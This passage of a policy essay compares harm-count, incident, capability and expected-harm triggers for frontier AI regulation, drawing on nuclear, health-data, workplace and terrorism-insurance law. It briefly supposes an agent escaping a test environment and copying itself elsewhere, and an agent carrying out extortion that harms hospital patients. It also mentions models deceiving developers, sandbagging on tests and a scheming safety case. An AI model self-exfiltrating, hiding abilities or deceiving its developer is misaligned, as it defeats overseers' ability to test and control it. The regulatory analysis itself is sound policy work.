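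Existing law on punitive damages is the most immediate obstacle. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so a merely negligent developer would owe none. The state also generally excludes them from a family's own wrongful-death claim, although the dead person's estate can seek them separately. Weil argued that punitive damages should be available without malice. A legislature could make that change, but it couldn't override the Supreme Court's constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the middle row of the table might survive, but the one in the last row almost certainly would not.

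A later decision, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), creates a difficulty even for modest awards. The Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. The jury can consider the danger to others only when judging how badly the company behaved. Weil's award is meant to deter companies from putting millions of people at risk, not to punish harm to them, but its size still depends directly on the harm those people might have suffered. A fine or tax based on the risk would avoid this problem, and the money would not go to whichever victim happened to sue.

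### Whether these laws were ever meant to compensate victims

Defenders of catastrophic-risk laws can reply that these laws were never meant to compensate victims. SB 53 requires developers to plan for disasters, while negligence and consumer-protection law deal with people who have been hurt. On this view, SB 53's lack of a remedy for the Raine family is no more a defect than negligence law's lack of a requirement for safety frameworks. Cimino made a similar point about the AEGIS draft when he said its threshold doesn't absolve companies of liability.

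This reply is legally correct for the existing state laws, since they leave other claims intact. It is less convincing in practice when victims can't find out what happened. Families in the chatbot cases often have the conversations. The families of the 12 patients in the hospital attack would have no such record, and the criminal would be unlikely to tell them which model he used. The developer might know, but it probably wouldn't have to report the attack to California, and the state would keep any report confidential, so the families wouldn't know whom they had a right to sue. A legislature could fix this without changing the harm count by requiring a developer to tell injured people, or their lawyers, when it finds that its model contributed to their injuries.

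The reply fails completely for SB 3444, which would have taken existing claims away from the victims of the largest disasters. It would also fail for the AEGIS draft if Calvin's reading is right, because states would lose a way to prevent harms that the federal power doesn't cover. Congress could avoid that result by stating that the law preserves any state claim for damages, penalties or an injunction over harm below the count.

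## How harm counts have worked in other fields of law

American law used harm counts for nuclear accidents, health data, workplace injuries and terrorism before anyone proposed them for AI. These fields differ a lot in what happens when an event reaches the count and in what can be done when it falls short.

| Field | Count | Effect of reaching it | Below the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Five people dead or hospitalised, or damage above set sums, plus a large release of radiation | Plant owners lose some legal defences | Ordinary lawsuits and insurance payments |
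| Health data | 500 people affected | Prompt report to the government, which then investigates | Yearly report; investigation is optional |
| Workplace injuries, until 2015 | Three workers hospitalised in one incident | Report within eight hours | Employer's own records; inspection is optional |
| Terrorism insurance | More than $5 million in insured losses | Treasury may certify the attack, which can lead to federal payments | Ordinary insurance |

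### Nuclear accidents and Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear plant owners can owe after an accident and requires them to have insurance for claims. In 1966, Congress made it easier to sue over the worst accidents. If the federal regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", people who sue have longer to file and don't have to prove that the owner was negligent. The owner also can't argue that they contributed to their own injuries. People who sue must still prove their injury, what it cost them and that the accident caused it (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980).

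An accident must pass two tests, which are set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*. One is about radiation outside the plant. A dose of more than 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body of someone who was or could have been there is enough. The other is about harm outside the plant, and any of these is enough:

- five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material;
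- one person suffers $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers $5 million;
- at least 50 people each suffer $5,000 in damage, and the total reaches $1 million.

The casualty count includes only deaths and hospital stays that have happened, but the damage figures include losses that will probably follow.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. More than a year later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because too little radiation had escaped. The largest dose anyone received was probably about 75 millirem, less than half a percent of the 20 rem threshold. The Commission's staff also calculated doses for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was highest, and even those were 4 to 25 times below the thresholds.

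The casualty count therefore didn't decide the case, and the Commission made no finding on the harm test. Lawyers for local residents argued that the damage was far above the required sums. The Commission replied that claims for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values were very hard to value before a trial, and it doubted that Congress had meant to include losses that a large release of radiation hadn't caused. A similar argument could arise over lost business under California's SB 53.

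Insurers paid residents anyway. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They later settled a class action over economic losses. Claims and litigation cost the insurers about $71 million, and the last case ended in 2003. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that Three Mile Island had produced more claims than any other accident under the Act, and that no accident had exhausted the first layer of insurance. The insurers could pay quickly because the plant was already insured and they didn't need an official finding first.

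Critics of the decision wanted lower thresholds. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had petitioned for them in 1979 on behalf of five residents. The Commission also had some doubts about its criteria, and in 1985 it proposed three alternatives, two of which would have cut the whole-body dose threshold from 20 rem to 5. In *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2000), Travers, the Commission's senior staff official, recommended keeping the old criteria, arguing that Congress had meant the rule for exceptional accidents and that 5 rem was close to the dose allowed for nuclear workers. The Commission agreed, 21 years after the petition. Public Citizen criticized the delay in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

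Travers also thought that the count of five people might matter less than the damage figures. Three Mile Island had cost more than $70 million with no reported injuries, so another accident would probably reach $5 million in damage before it put five people in hospital. Inflation has made this more likely, because the $5 million figure has not changed since 1968. The $1 billion figure in the state AI laws is also a fixed sum.

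The high threshold did limited harm because the regulator could act without it being met. The Commission's ordinary radiation limits are much lower and apply whether or not anyone is hurt. Travers explained that federal evacuation guidelines also use lower doses because they are meant to protect people during an accident, while the 1966 rule changes the terms of the lawsuits afterwards. The same reasoning suggests that an AI law shouldn't automatically use the same threshold to decide when developers must report a danger and when they must pay for a disaster.

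### The 500-person line for health data

Since 2009, American hospitals, health insurers and similar organisations have had to give notice when someone improperly obtains or sees patients' unencrypted information. The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the rules in its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. The organisation must tell the affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach, however few they are. If the breach affects 500 or more patients, the organisation must tell HHS at the same time. If more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also alert the news media.

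The organisation can wait until after the end of the year to report smaller breaches to HHS together. If a clinic discovers in January 2026 that it has exposed the records of 499 patients, HHS may not hear about it until March 1, 2027.

The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rules for HHS, can investigate a breach of any size. Its policy is to investigate every breach that affects 500 or more people, and it chooses among the rest. The figures for breaches that occurred in 2024 show how much this matters:

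| | 500 or more people | Fewer than 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches reported | 663 | 74,299 |
| People affected | About 242.9 million | About 340,600 |
| Investigations opened | 663 | 2 |

There is a good case for these priorities. The large breaches accounted for more than 99.8% of the people affected, and one attack exposed the records of about 192 million. The average small breach affected fewer than five people, and many were mistakes such as sending test results to the wrong patient. Investigating all 74,299 would leave an office little time for other work.

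But small breaches can also be signs of a larger problem, and for years OCR could easily have missed it. *OCR Should Strengthen Its Followup of Breaches of Patient Health Information* (2015), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined random samples of the breaches reported between September 2009 and March 2011. OCR had investigated all 100 large breaches in the sample and none of the 150 small ones. It hadn't entered the small ones in its case-tracking system, so its staff couldn't easily see when one organisation kept having them. Six organisations in the sample had each reported between 2 and 18 small breaches.

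An organisation with 18 breaches of 100 patients each would have exposed 1,800 records without reaching 500 in any one breach. The single-incident rule in the AI laws creates the same problem. Nobody knows how many of the small breaches involved violations, because nobody investigated them. The office had found a violation in 93% of the large-breach cases it had closed.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights accepted the Inspector General's recommendations and upgraded its tracking system. Its *OCR Announces Initiative to More Widely Investigate Breaches Affecting Fewer than 500* (August 2016) promised more investigations of small breaches because their causes could reveal wider failures. The National Law Review reported that regional offices would consider how sensitive the information was and whether one organisation had sent in many similar reports. Ropes & Gray (2016), a law firm, named five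 settlements over small breaches since 2013, which shows that an organisation could face consequences for a breach below the 500-person threshold.

The figures for 2024 suggest that the initiative didn't last. They may understate the office's work on small cases, since it can also act on complaints and tips, but two investigations out of 74,299 reports is very few. The threshold is still 500. Legally, it mainly determines when and whom an organisation must notify, but in practice it has largely determined which breaches the government investigates. A state agency that receives AI incident reports could likewise use a harm count to decide which incidents to investigate, even if the law lets it investigate any of them.

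### From three hospitalised workers to one

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has twice lowered the number of hospitalised workers that triggers an employer's duty to report an accident. Employers have long had to report any death at work. Until 1994, they had to report a non-fatal accident only if it put at least five workers in hospital. OSHA then lowered the number to three, and on January 1, 2015, to one. Employers must now report a single hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours, and a death within eight hours.

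The old rule counted only workers hurt in the same incident. If a machine with a missing guard put one worker in hospital in March, another in June and a third in September, the employer didn't have to notify OSHA of any of the injuries. It had to record them in its own log, but an inspector would see the log only by visiting or asking for it.

OSHA wanted to find out about dangerous workplaces sooner. In its 2016 review of the new rule's first year, it explained that inspectors investigating a death had too often found a history of serious injuries at the same workplace. OSHA received 10,388 reports of severe injuries in 2015, including 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations. Employers would not have had to report most of these under the old rule, because few accidents send three people to hospital at once.

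The extra reports didn't overwhelm OSHA, partly because it didn't send an inspector to every workplace. In most cases it asked employers to investigate and explain how they would prevent another injury. This took few resources, but it relied on employers to be honest about their mistakes. OSHA also suspected that employers were still failing to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries. Lowering a harm threshold doesn't help much if companies don't know about the duty to report or ignore it.

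The count never limited OSHA's other powers. The agency could inspect a workplace where nobody had been hurt and fine the employer for a missing machine guard. Anthropic compared its procedure for halting a model to urgent court orders, which don't require a minimum number of victims either.

### Terrorism insurance and the attacks nobody certified

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires them to offer businesses this cover, and in return the federal government pays part of the insurers' losses from a very large attack. It pays only if the Secretary of the Treasury certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, and the Secretary can't certify an attack that causes $5 million or less in property and casualty insurance losses.

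A second threshold determines whether the government pays anything. Congress introduced it in 2006 at $50 million and raised it in stages to $200 million by 2020. It now applies to the total insured losses from all certified attacks in a calendar year. The $5 million threshold applies to each attack separately and hasn't changed since 2002.

The Treasury had not certified any attack by the time of its 2024 report to Congress on the program, and it does not appear to have certified one since. The uncertified attacks include the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured more than 260, and the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, in which a gunman killed 49 people.

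This is partly because the Act counts insured losses rather than victims. It excludes health and life insurance, so the losses it counts from a shooting that kills dozens of people can be fairly small. A harm count based on property damage has the same weakness when most of the harm is to people, which is one reason to have a separate casualty figure, as the AI laws do.

Businesses hurt by an uncertified attack can still claim on their ordinary insurance, and some are better off that way because many policies exclude only certified attacks. If a shop near the Boston Marathon finish line had turned down terrorism cover, its ordinary policy might have paid for a broken window, but certification could have given the insurer a reason to refuse. Reaching a harm count can therefore leave some victims worse off. The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have had this effect on a much larger scale.

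Boston also showed that a count can leave a long period of uncertainty if it takes effect only when an official announces it. The Act had set no deadline for the decision, and in 2015 Congress told the Treasury to write rules setting a timetable for it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Harms are easier to count in these fields than they would be for AI. A hospital can usually work out whose records it exposed, and an employer normally learns when a workplace accident has hospitalized someone. Radiation from a damaged reactor is measurable, and its source is obvious. Injuries from an AI-assisted attack are much harder to trace to a model, so even a threshold of one injury can be difficult to apply.

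OSHA and the health-data office also had thousands of cases a year to learn from. OSHA could see which cases it was missing with a threshold of three hospitalisations, and lower it. Legislators writing AI laws have almost no comparable record of losses, so they can't know whether 50 people is a sensible threshold or whether 20 would cover many more cases.

The nuclear rule is the closest match, because Congress wrote it before any American power plant had a major accident. Travers recalled that legislators had expected a catastrophe with a sudden, large release of radiation. The accident at Three Mile Island instead lasted for weeks, released little radiation and caused most of its losses through an evacuation, so the regulator struggled to apply its criteria. The AI laws may have a similar problem, since they focus on mass casualties and the Hugging Face intrusion apparently injured nobody.

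Lack of experience is a reason to collect reports of smaller events, as OSHA now does, and to revise the numbers as evidence comes in. It is a weaker reason to lower other thresholds, such as those for shutting down a model.

Lawsuits and penalties already provide some of the alternatives that worked in other fields. But the people around Three Mile Island also had an insurer ready to pay and a regulator that knew about the accident almost immediately, and the victims of a smaller AI disaster might have neither.

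## How harm-count, incident and risk triggers compare on the same events

A law can also measure danger by expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 10 deaths a year. A legislature could, for example, require extra safeguards for any model with an expected harm above five deaths a year.

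Expected harm and harm counts can rank dangers in opposite orders. Suppose a different model gives bad medical advice that kills 100 people a year, each in a separate incident.

| | Rare disaster | Separate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one incident | 10,000 | 1 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 100 |
| Realised-harm count of 50 | Applies only after the disaster | Never applies |
| Projected-harm count of 50 | Can apply now | Never applies |
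| Expected-harm threshold of five deaths a year | Applies now | Applies now |

The medical advice has ten times the expected harm of the disaster, but only the disaster can meet a projected-harm count. Over ten years, the advice would kill 1,000 people, while the disaster would have a 1% chance of happening.

There are good reasons to give the disaster more weight than its expected harm suggests, though they don't justify ignoring the separate deaths. The disaster could overwhelm hospitals, and nobody could correct the mistake partway through, whereas a developer could fix the medical advice after the first few deaths. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives extra weight to such events. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites such as chemical plants, says that decisions about precautions should reflect the risk of "large numbers of people being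 killed in one go".

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed treating an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The disaster in the table is five times as likely as that. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of people but sets no probability. Even HSE has been cautious about enforcing this kind of limit. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states a policy of not enforcing risk reductions when the only concern is that many people could die at once.

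AI developers mostly don't set limits on expected harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies define what is too dangerous to release by what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, and all 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that thresholds based on what a model can do often leave out other parts of the risk, such as who might want to attack and how.

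### From scenarios and tests to a threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used expected harm to look for a minimum threshold that all frontier developers could share. For each type of attack, they calculated:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

They began with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided it among ten types of attack. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI. They assumed that a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts.

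The chance of success came from a test. The UK's AI Security Institute had given models a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed all of them in 6 out of 10 tries. Anterola and colleagues therefore used a 60% success rate, and assumed that each success would do $4 million of harm:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

All ten types of attack added up to $67.9 billion a year. The comparison figure was the $1 billion in SB 53. To get below it, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what they would have if the model were public, perhaps by vetting customers and monitoring what they do.

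The proposed threshold is much simpler. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack using no more than 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). None of the listed models from before 2026 had done this. In April 2026, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, with GPT-5.5 succeeding in 2 of 10 tries. OpenAI had its own cyber threshold and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A shared threshold would have applied to both companies.

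To avoid relying on one lucky result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 tries and an 87% chance in 40. They do require evaluators to fix the number of tries beforehand.

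The dollar figures are much less certain than the test results:

- The $500 billion estimate could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. The result for a public model then ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.
- Anterola and colleagues chose the division among types of attack themselves, as well as the figures for how much each way of releasing a model limits access. They cite no measurements for the effect of limiting access.
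- Multiplying estimates for each stage of a network attack gives a success rate of 8.4%, not 60%. With the lower rate, the harm from advanced attacks on companies falls from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.
- The calculation ignores any help that AI gives to defenders.
- The $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, but the $1 billion in SB 53 must come from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference.

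Another problem with using these figures to justify the threshold is that the same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crimes, so the estimate is far above $1 billion on either side of the threshold. Anterola and colleagues accept that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. It is a capability trigger, based on the argument that completing a whole attack is a significant new ability.

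One attempt to set a threshold for biological weapons failed because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare. There is almost no record for checking estimates of how often people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. Expected harm is therefore hardest to estimate for one of the dangers that could kill the most people.

For AI that speeds up AI research, they set the threshold at progress five times the earlier rate for at least three months, without estimating harm. By their measure, progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

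Engineers have calculated the chance of nuclear accidents since the 1970s by listing the ways a reactor can fail and estimating the probability of each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method transfers poorly to AI because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list every way it could fail. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported no consensus on the best methods. The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless tells companies to use "state of the art" methods, without defining them.

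If a law used expected harm as its trigger today, a developer could avoid restrictions by arguing for a lower probability of harm, and a regulator would have trouble proving that estimate wrong. Expected harm is more useful for deciding which abilities to test and which safeguards to require.

### Four events under four triggers

Suppose four countries each let a regulator restrict an AI model, and their laws differ only in the trigger. In each country, the regulator must prove that the trigger has been met.

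- Under the realised-harm count, one incident must have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.
- Under the projected-harm count, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will do so.
- Under the incident trigger, a model must have escaped its developer's control or deceived its developer, or someone must have stolen its weights. Nobody has to be hurt.
- Under the capability trigger, tests must show that a model can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, or can break into a well-defended network without human help.

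Suppose four events happen in each country. A chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, and she dies. An agent escapes from a test environment and copies itself to another company's servers, but hurts nobody. In tests before release, a model guides novices through almost every step of making a chemical weapon. Finally, a criminal tells an agent to extort money from a company that stores records for many hospitals, and leaves the agent to work alone. The hospitals lose access to their records, and 200 patients die or are seriously injured.

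| Event | Trigger that applies | When | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | None | Never | Nothing, because it can't act |
| Escape with no injury | Incident | When someone discovers the escape | The model left its developer's control |
| Escape with no injury | Projected-harm count, possibly | After an assessment of the model | A similar escape could hurt more than 50 people |
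| Weapons help in tests | Capability | Before release | The model reached the level set for the test |
| Weapons help in tests | Projected-harm count | Before release | Someone could foreseeably use the model to hurt more than 50 people |
| 200 victims | Realised-harm count | After investigators confirm and trace the harm | More than 50 casualties, one incident, and the model's part in it |
| 200 victims | Projected-harm count | Before the attack if the risk was foreseeable; afterwards if it remains | One attack could hurt more than 50 people |
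| 200 victims | Capability | Before release, if tests revealed the ability | The model could break into a well-defended network |

None of the triggers applies to the death of the patient, although her family could still sue. A legislature could add any death to the list of incidents, as the EU does for reporting. But restricting a model after every death would be drastic, so requiring a report makes more sense.

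The incident trigger applies to the harmless escape but not to the attack with 200 victims, because it lists malfunctions and the agent in the attack did what its user wanted. Such a trigger can exclude the worst events if a criminal uses a model that is working as intended.

For the model that helps with weapons, the projected-harm count and the capability trigger can both apply before anyone is hurt. The regulator would probably use the same test results for both, but the projected-harm count would also require evidence that someone could get the materials and use the weapon against more than 50 people.

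After the hospital disaster, the realised-harm count would let the regulator restrict the model even if the developer had already fixed the weakness, in which case the restriction would be more a punishment than a precaution.

The result could change if the developer had the burden of proof. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that more testing would show a threshold had been crossed. In such a case, the evidence might not settle whether the model has a dangerous ability, so whichever side had the burden of proof might lose.

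### What waiting for 50 victims could cost

Nobody knows how often small AI incidents happen compared with large ones, so this calculation is only an illustration. If the chance of a harmful event having at least *n* victims is 1/*n*, then every event has at least one victim, half have at least two, and 2% have at least 50.

One in 50 events harms at least 50 people, so a regulator that can't act until an event is that large will see an average of 49 smaller events first. These average about four victims each, so together they harm about 196 people.

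For any threshold *n*, there are on average *n* − 1 smaller events. Together they harm an average of *n* × ln *n* people, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Victims needed in one event | Smaller events that come first | Victims of the smaller events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 23 |
| 50 | 49 | About 196 |
| 100 | 99 | About 460 |

Doubling the threshold from 50 to 100 more than doubles the number of victims, because the regulator waits through more events, some of them larger.

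The table leaves out the victims of the event that reaches the threshold. Half of the events with at least 50 victims have at least 100, and one in 20 has at least 1,000. The regulator may also get no warning before the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent, because the first event has a 2% chance of reaching 50 victims. There is an 18% chance that at least one of the first ten events does.

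The calculation assumes that severity is continuous, so an event can have 3.7 victims. With whole numbers of victims and the same 1/*n* rule, the total for a threshold of 50 would be about 175 instead of 196. The calculation also assumes that events are independent, although criminals might copy a successful attack, and that nobody learns from earlier events. A real developer would probably fix some weaknesses after the first few, so fewer people might be hurt.

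The result depends most on how common large events are assumed to be. If the chance of at least *n* victims were 1/*n*², large events would be much rarer, and about 2,500 smaller events, with 4,900 victims in total, would come before one that reached 50. If the chance were 1/√*n*, large events would be more common, and only about six smaller events, with 43 victims in total, would come first, but one in ten of the events that reached 50 would have at least 5,000 victims.

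The drawback of a harm-count trigger is that the government can do nothing until an event reaches the count. Officials don't have to wait for that under the three state laws, whose penalties don't depend on a harm count.

### The case for each trigger

Harm counts are easy for the public, companies and judges to understand, and they limit officials' discretion. A realised-harm count limits discretion more than a projected-harm count, because people can check actual casualties but can only estimate possible ones.

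A number also makes safety claims easier to check. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, but didn't define severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) had to supply its own definition before assessing the claim: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

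An incident list's main advantage is that a developer can see many of the events itself. It may find a model's escape in its logs on the day it happens, and nobody has to forecast what comes next. But legislators can only list the events they think of, and they have to define them clearly. An overly broad list could let a regulator restrict a model over a minor malfunction.

Capability tests can give the earliest warning, sometimes before a model leaves the developer's computers, but they don't always give it in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

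Test results also depend on how the test is run. In the simulated network attack, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. A developer that wanted its model to stay below a threshold could choose a low limit, so the law or an outside evaluator needs to set the test conditions. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI systems might themselves conceal dangerous abilities during tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

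A test can also be accurate but measure the wrong ability. Google DeepMind assumed that a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting secretly to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers disagreed, citing the July 2024 outage, in which one faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers without any secrecy. A model judged safe on a test of secrecy could therefore still cause a disaster by mistake.

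### A tiered design

A legislature can set different triggers for different obligations. An unnecessary report takes some of a developer's staff time, but an unnecessary shutdown could cost the developer and its customers hundreds of millions of dollars. It makes sense to require little evidence for a report and much more for a shutdown.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends something similar for a government-led AI project. Developers would have to report an ability well before it posed an unacceptable risk, and the reporting thresholds would be especially cautious while methods for testing AI are immature.

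Other regulators already vary their response. HSE handles most accidents that kill one person through its normal procedures, such as starting an investigation the next working day. If an accident is still going on, HSE staff also consider how many more people could be hurt before deciding whether to use the procedure for major incidents. DORA, the EU law on technology failures at financial companies, uses several measures of size. Gomez and colleagues say these include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration above 24 hours, and costs above €100,000.

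A similar system for frontier AI could have four tiers:

| What has happened | What the government can do | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| A model contributed to a death or injury, or a listed incident occurred without one | Require a report | The developer explains what it knows |
| Several small events have the same cause, a model has escaped control, or tests show a dangerous ability | Require more tests and an outside assessment | The regulator shows that the events or test results meet the rule |
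| A model has a dangerous ability and its safeguards fail an inspection | Restrict its release or certain uses until the developer fixes them | The regulator proves both the ability and the failure |
| One incident could foreseeably hurt more than 50 people, and smaller restrictions wouldn't prevent it | Suspend the model, with a quick review by a judge | The regulator proves the risk and explains why smaller restrictions would fail |

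The patient's death from bad medical advice would now lead to a report, and several similar deaths would lead to an assessment. The harmless escape would require both a report and an assessment. If the safeguards on the model that helps with chemical weapons failed an inspection, its developer would have to improve them before release, and a regulator could suspend the model if the improvements weren't enough. The best chance to prevent the hospital disaster would come before release, when tests might show that the agent could break into a well-defended network.

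In this design, only the strongest power depends on the projected-harm count. The number therefore matters less, because the government could still use its weaker powers to restrict a model that might hurt 20 people at a time. None of the four tiers needs a realised-harm count, though a legislature could use one to require a public inquiry after a disaster.

Each tier would need its own definitions, which would give companies and regulators more to argue about. There are also no settled standards for inspecting many AI safeguards. Legislators could start with the reports, which need the least new science, and use them to improve the other tiers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments be able to change both the numbers in their thresholds and what those numbers measure.

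The bigger danger is that nobody acts on the reports, as has mostly happened with small breaches of American health data. A law could avoid this by automatically requiring an assessment once two serious incidents have the same cause. In the example of five separate hospital attacks that each kill 12 people, the assessment would begin after the second attack, at 24 deaths, if the developer could trace both attacks to its model.
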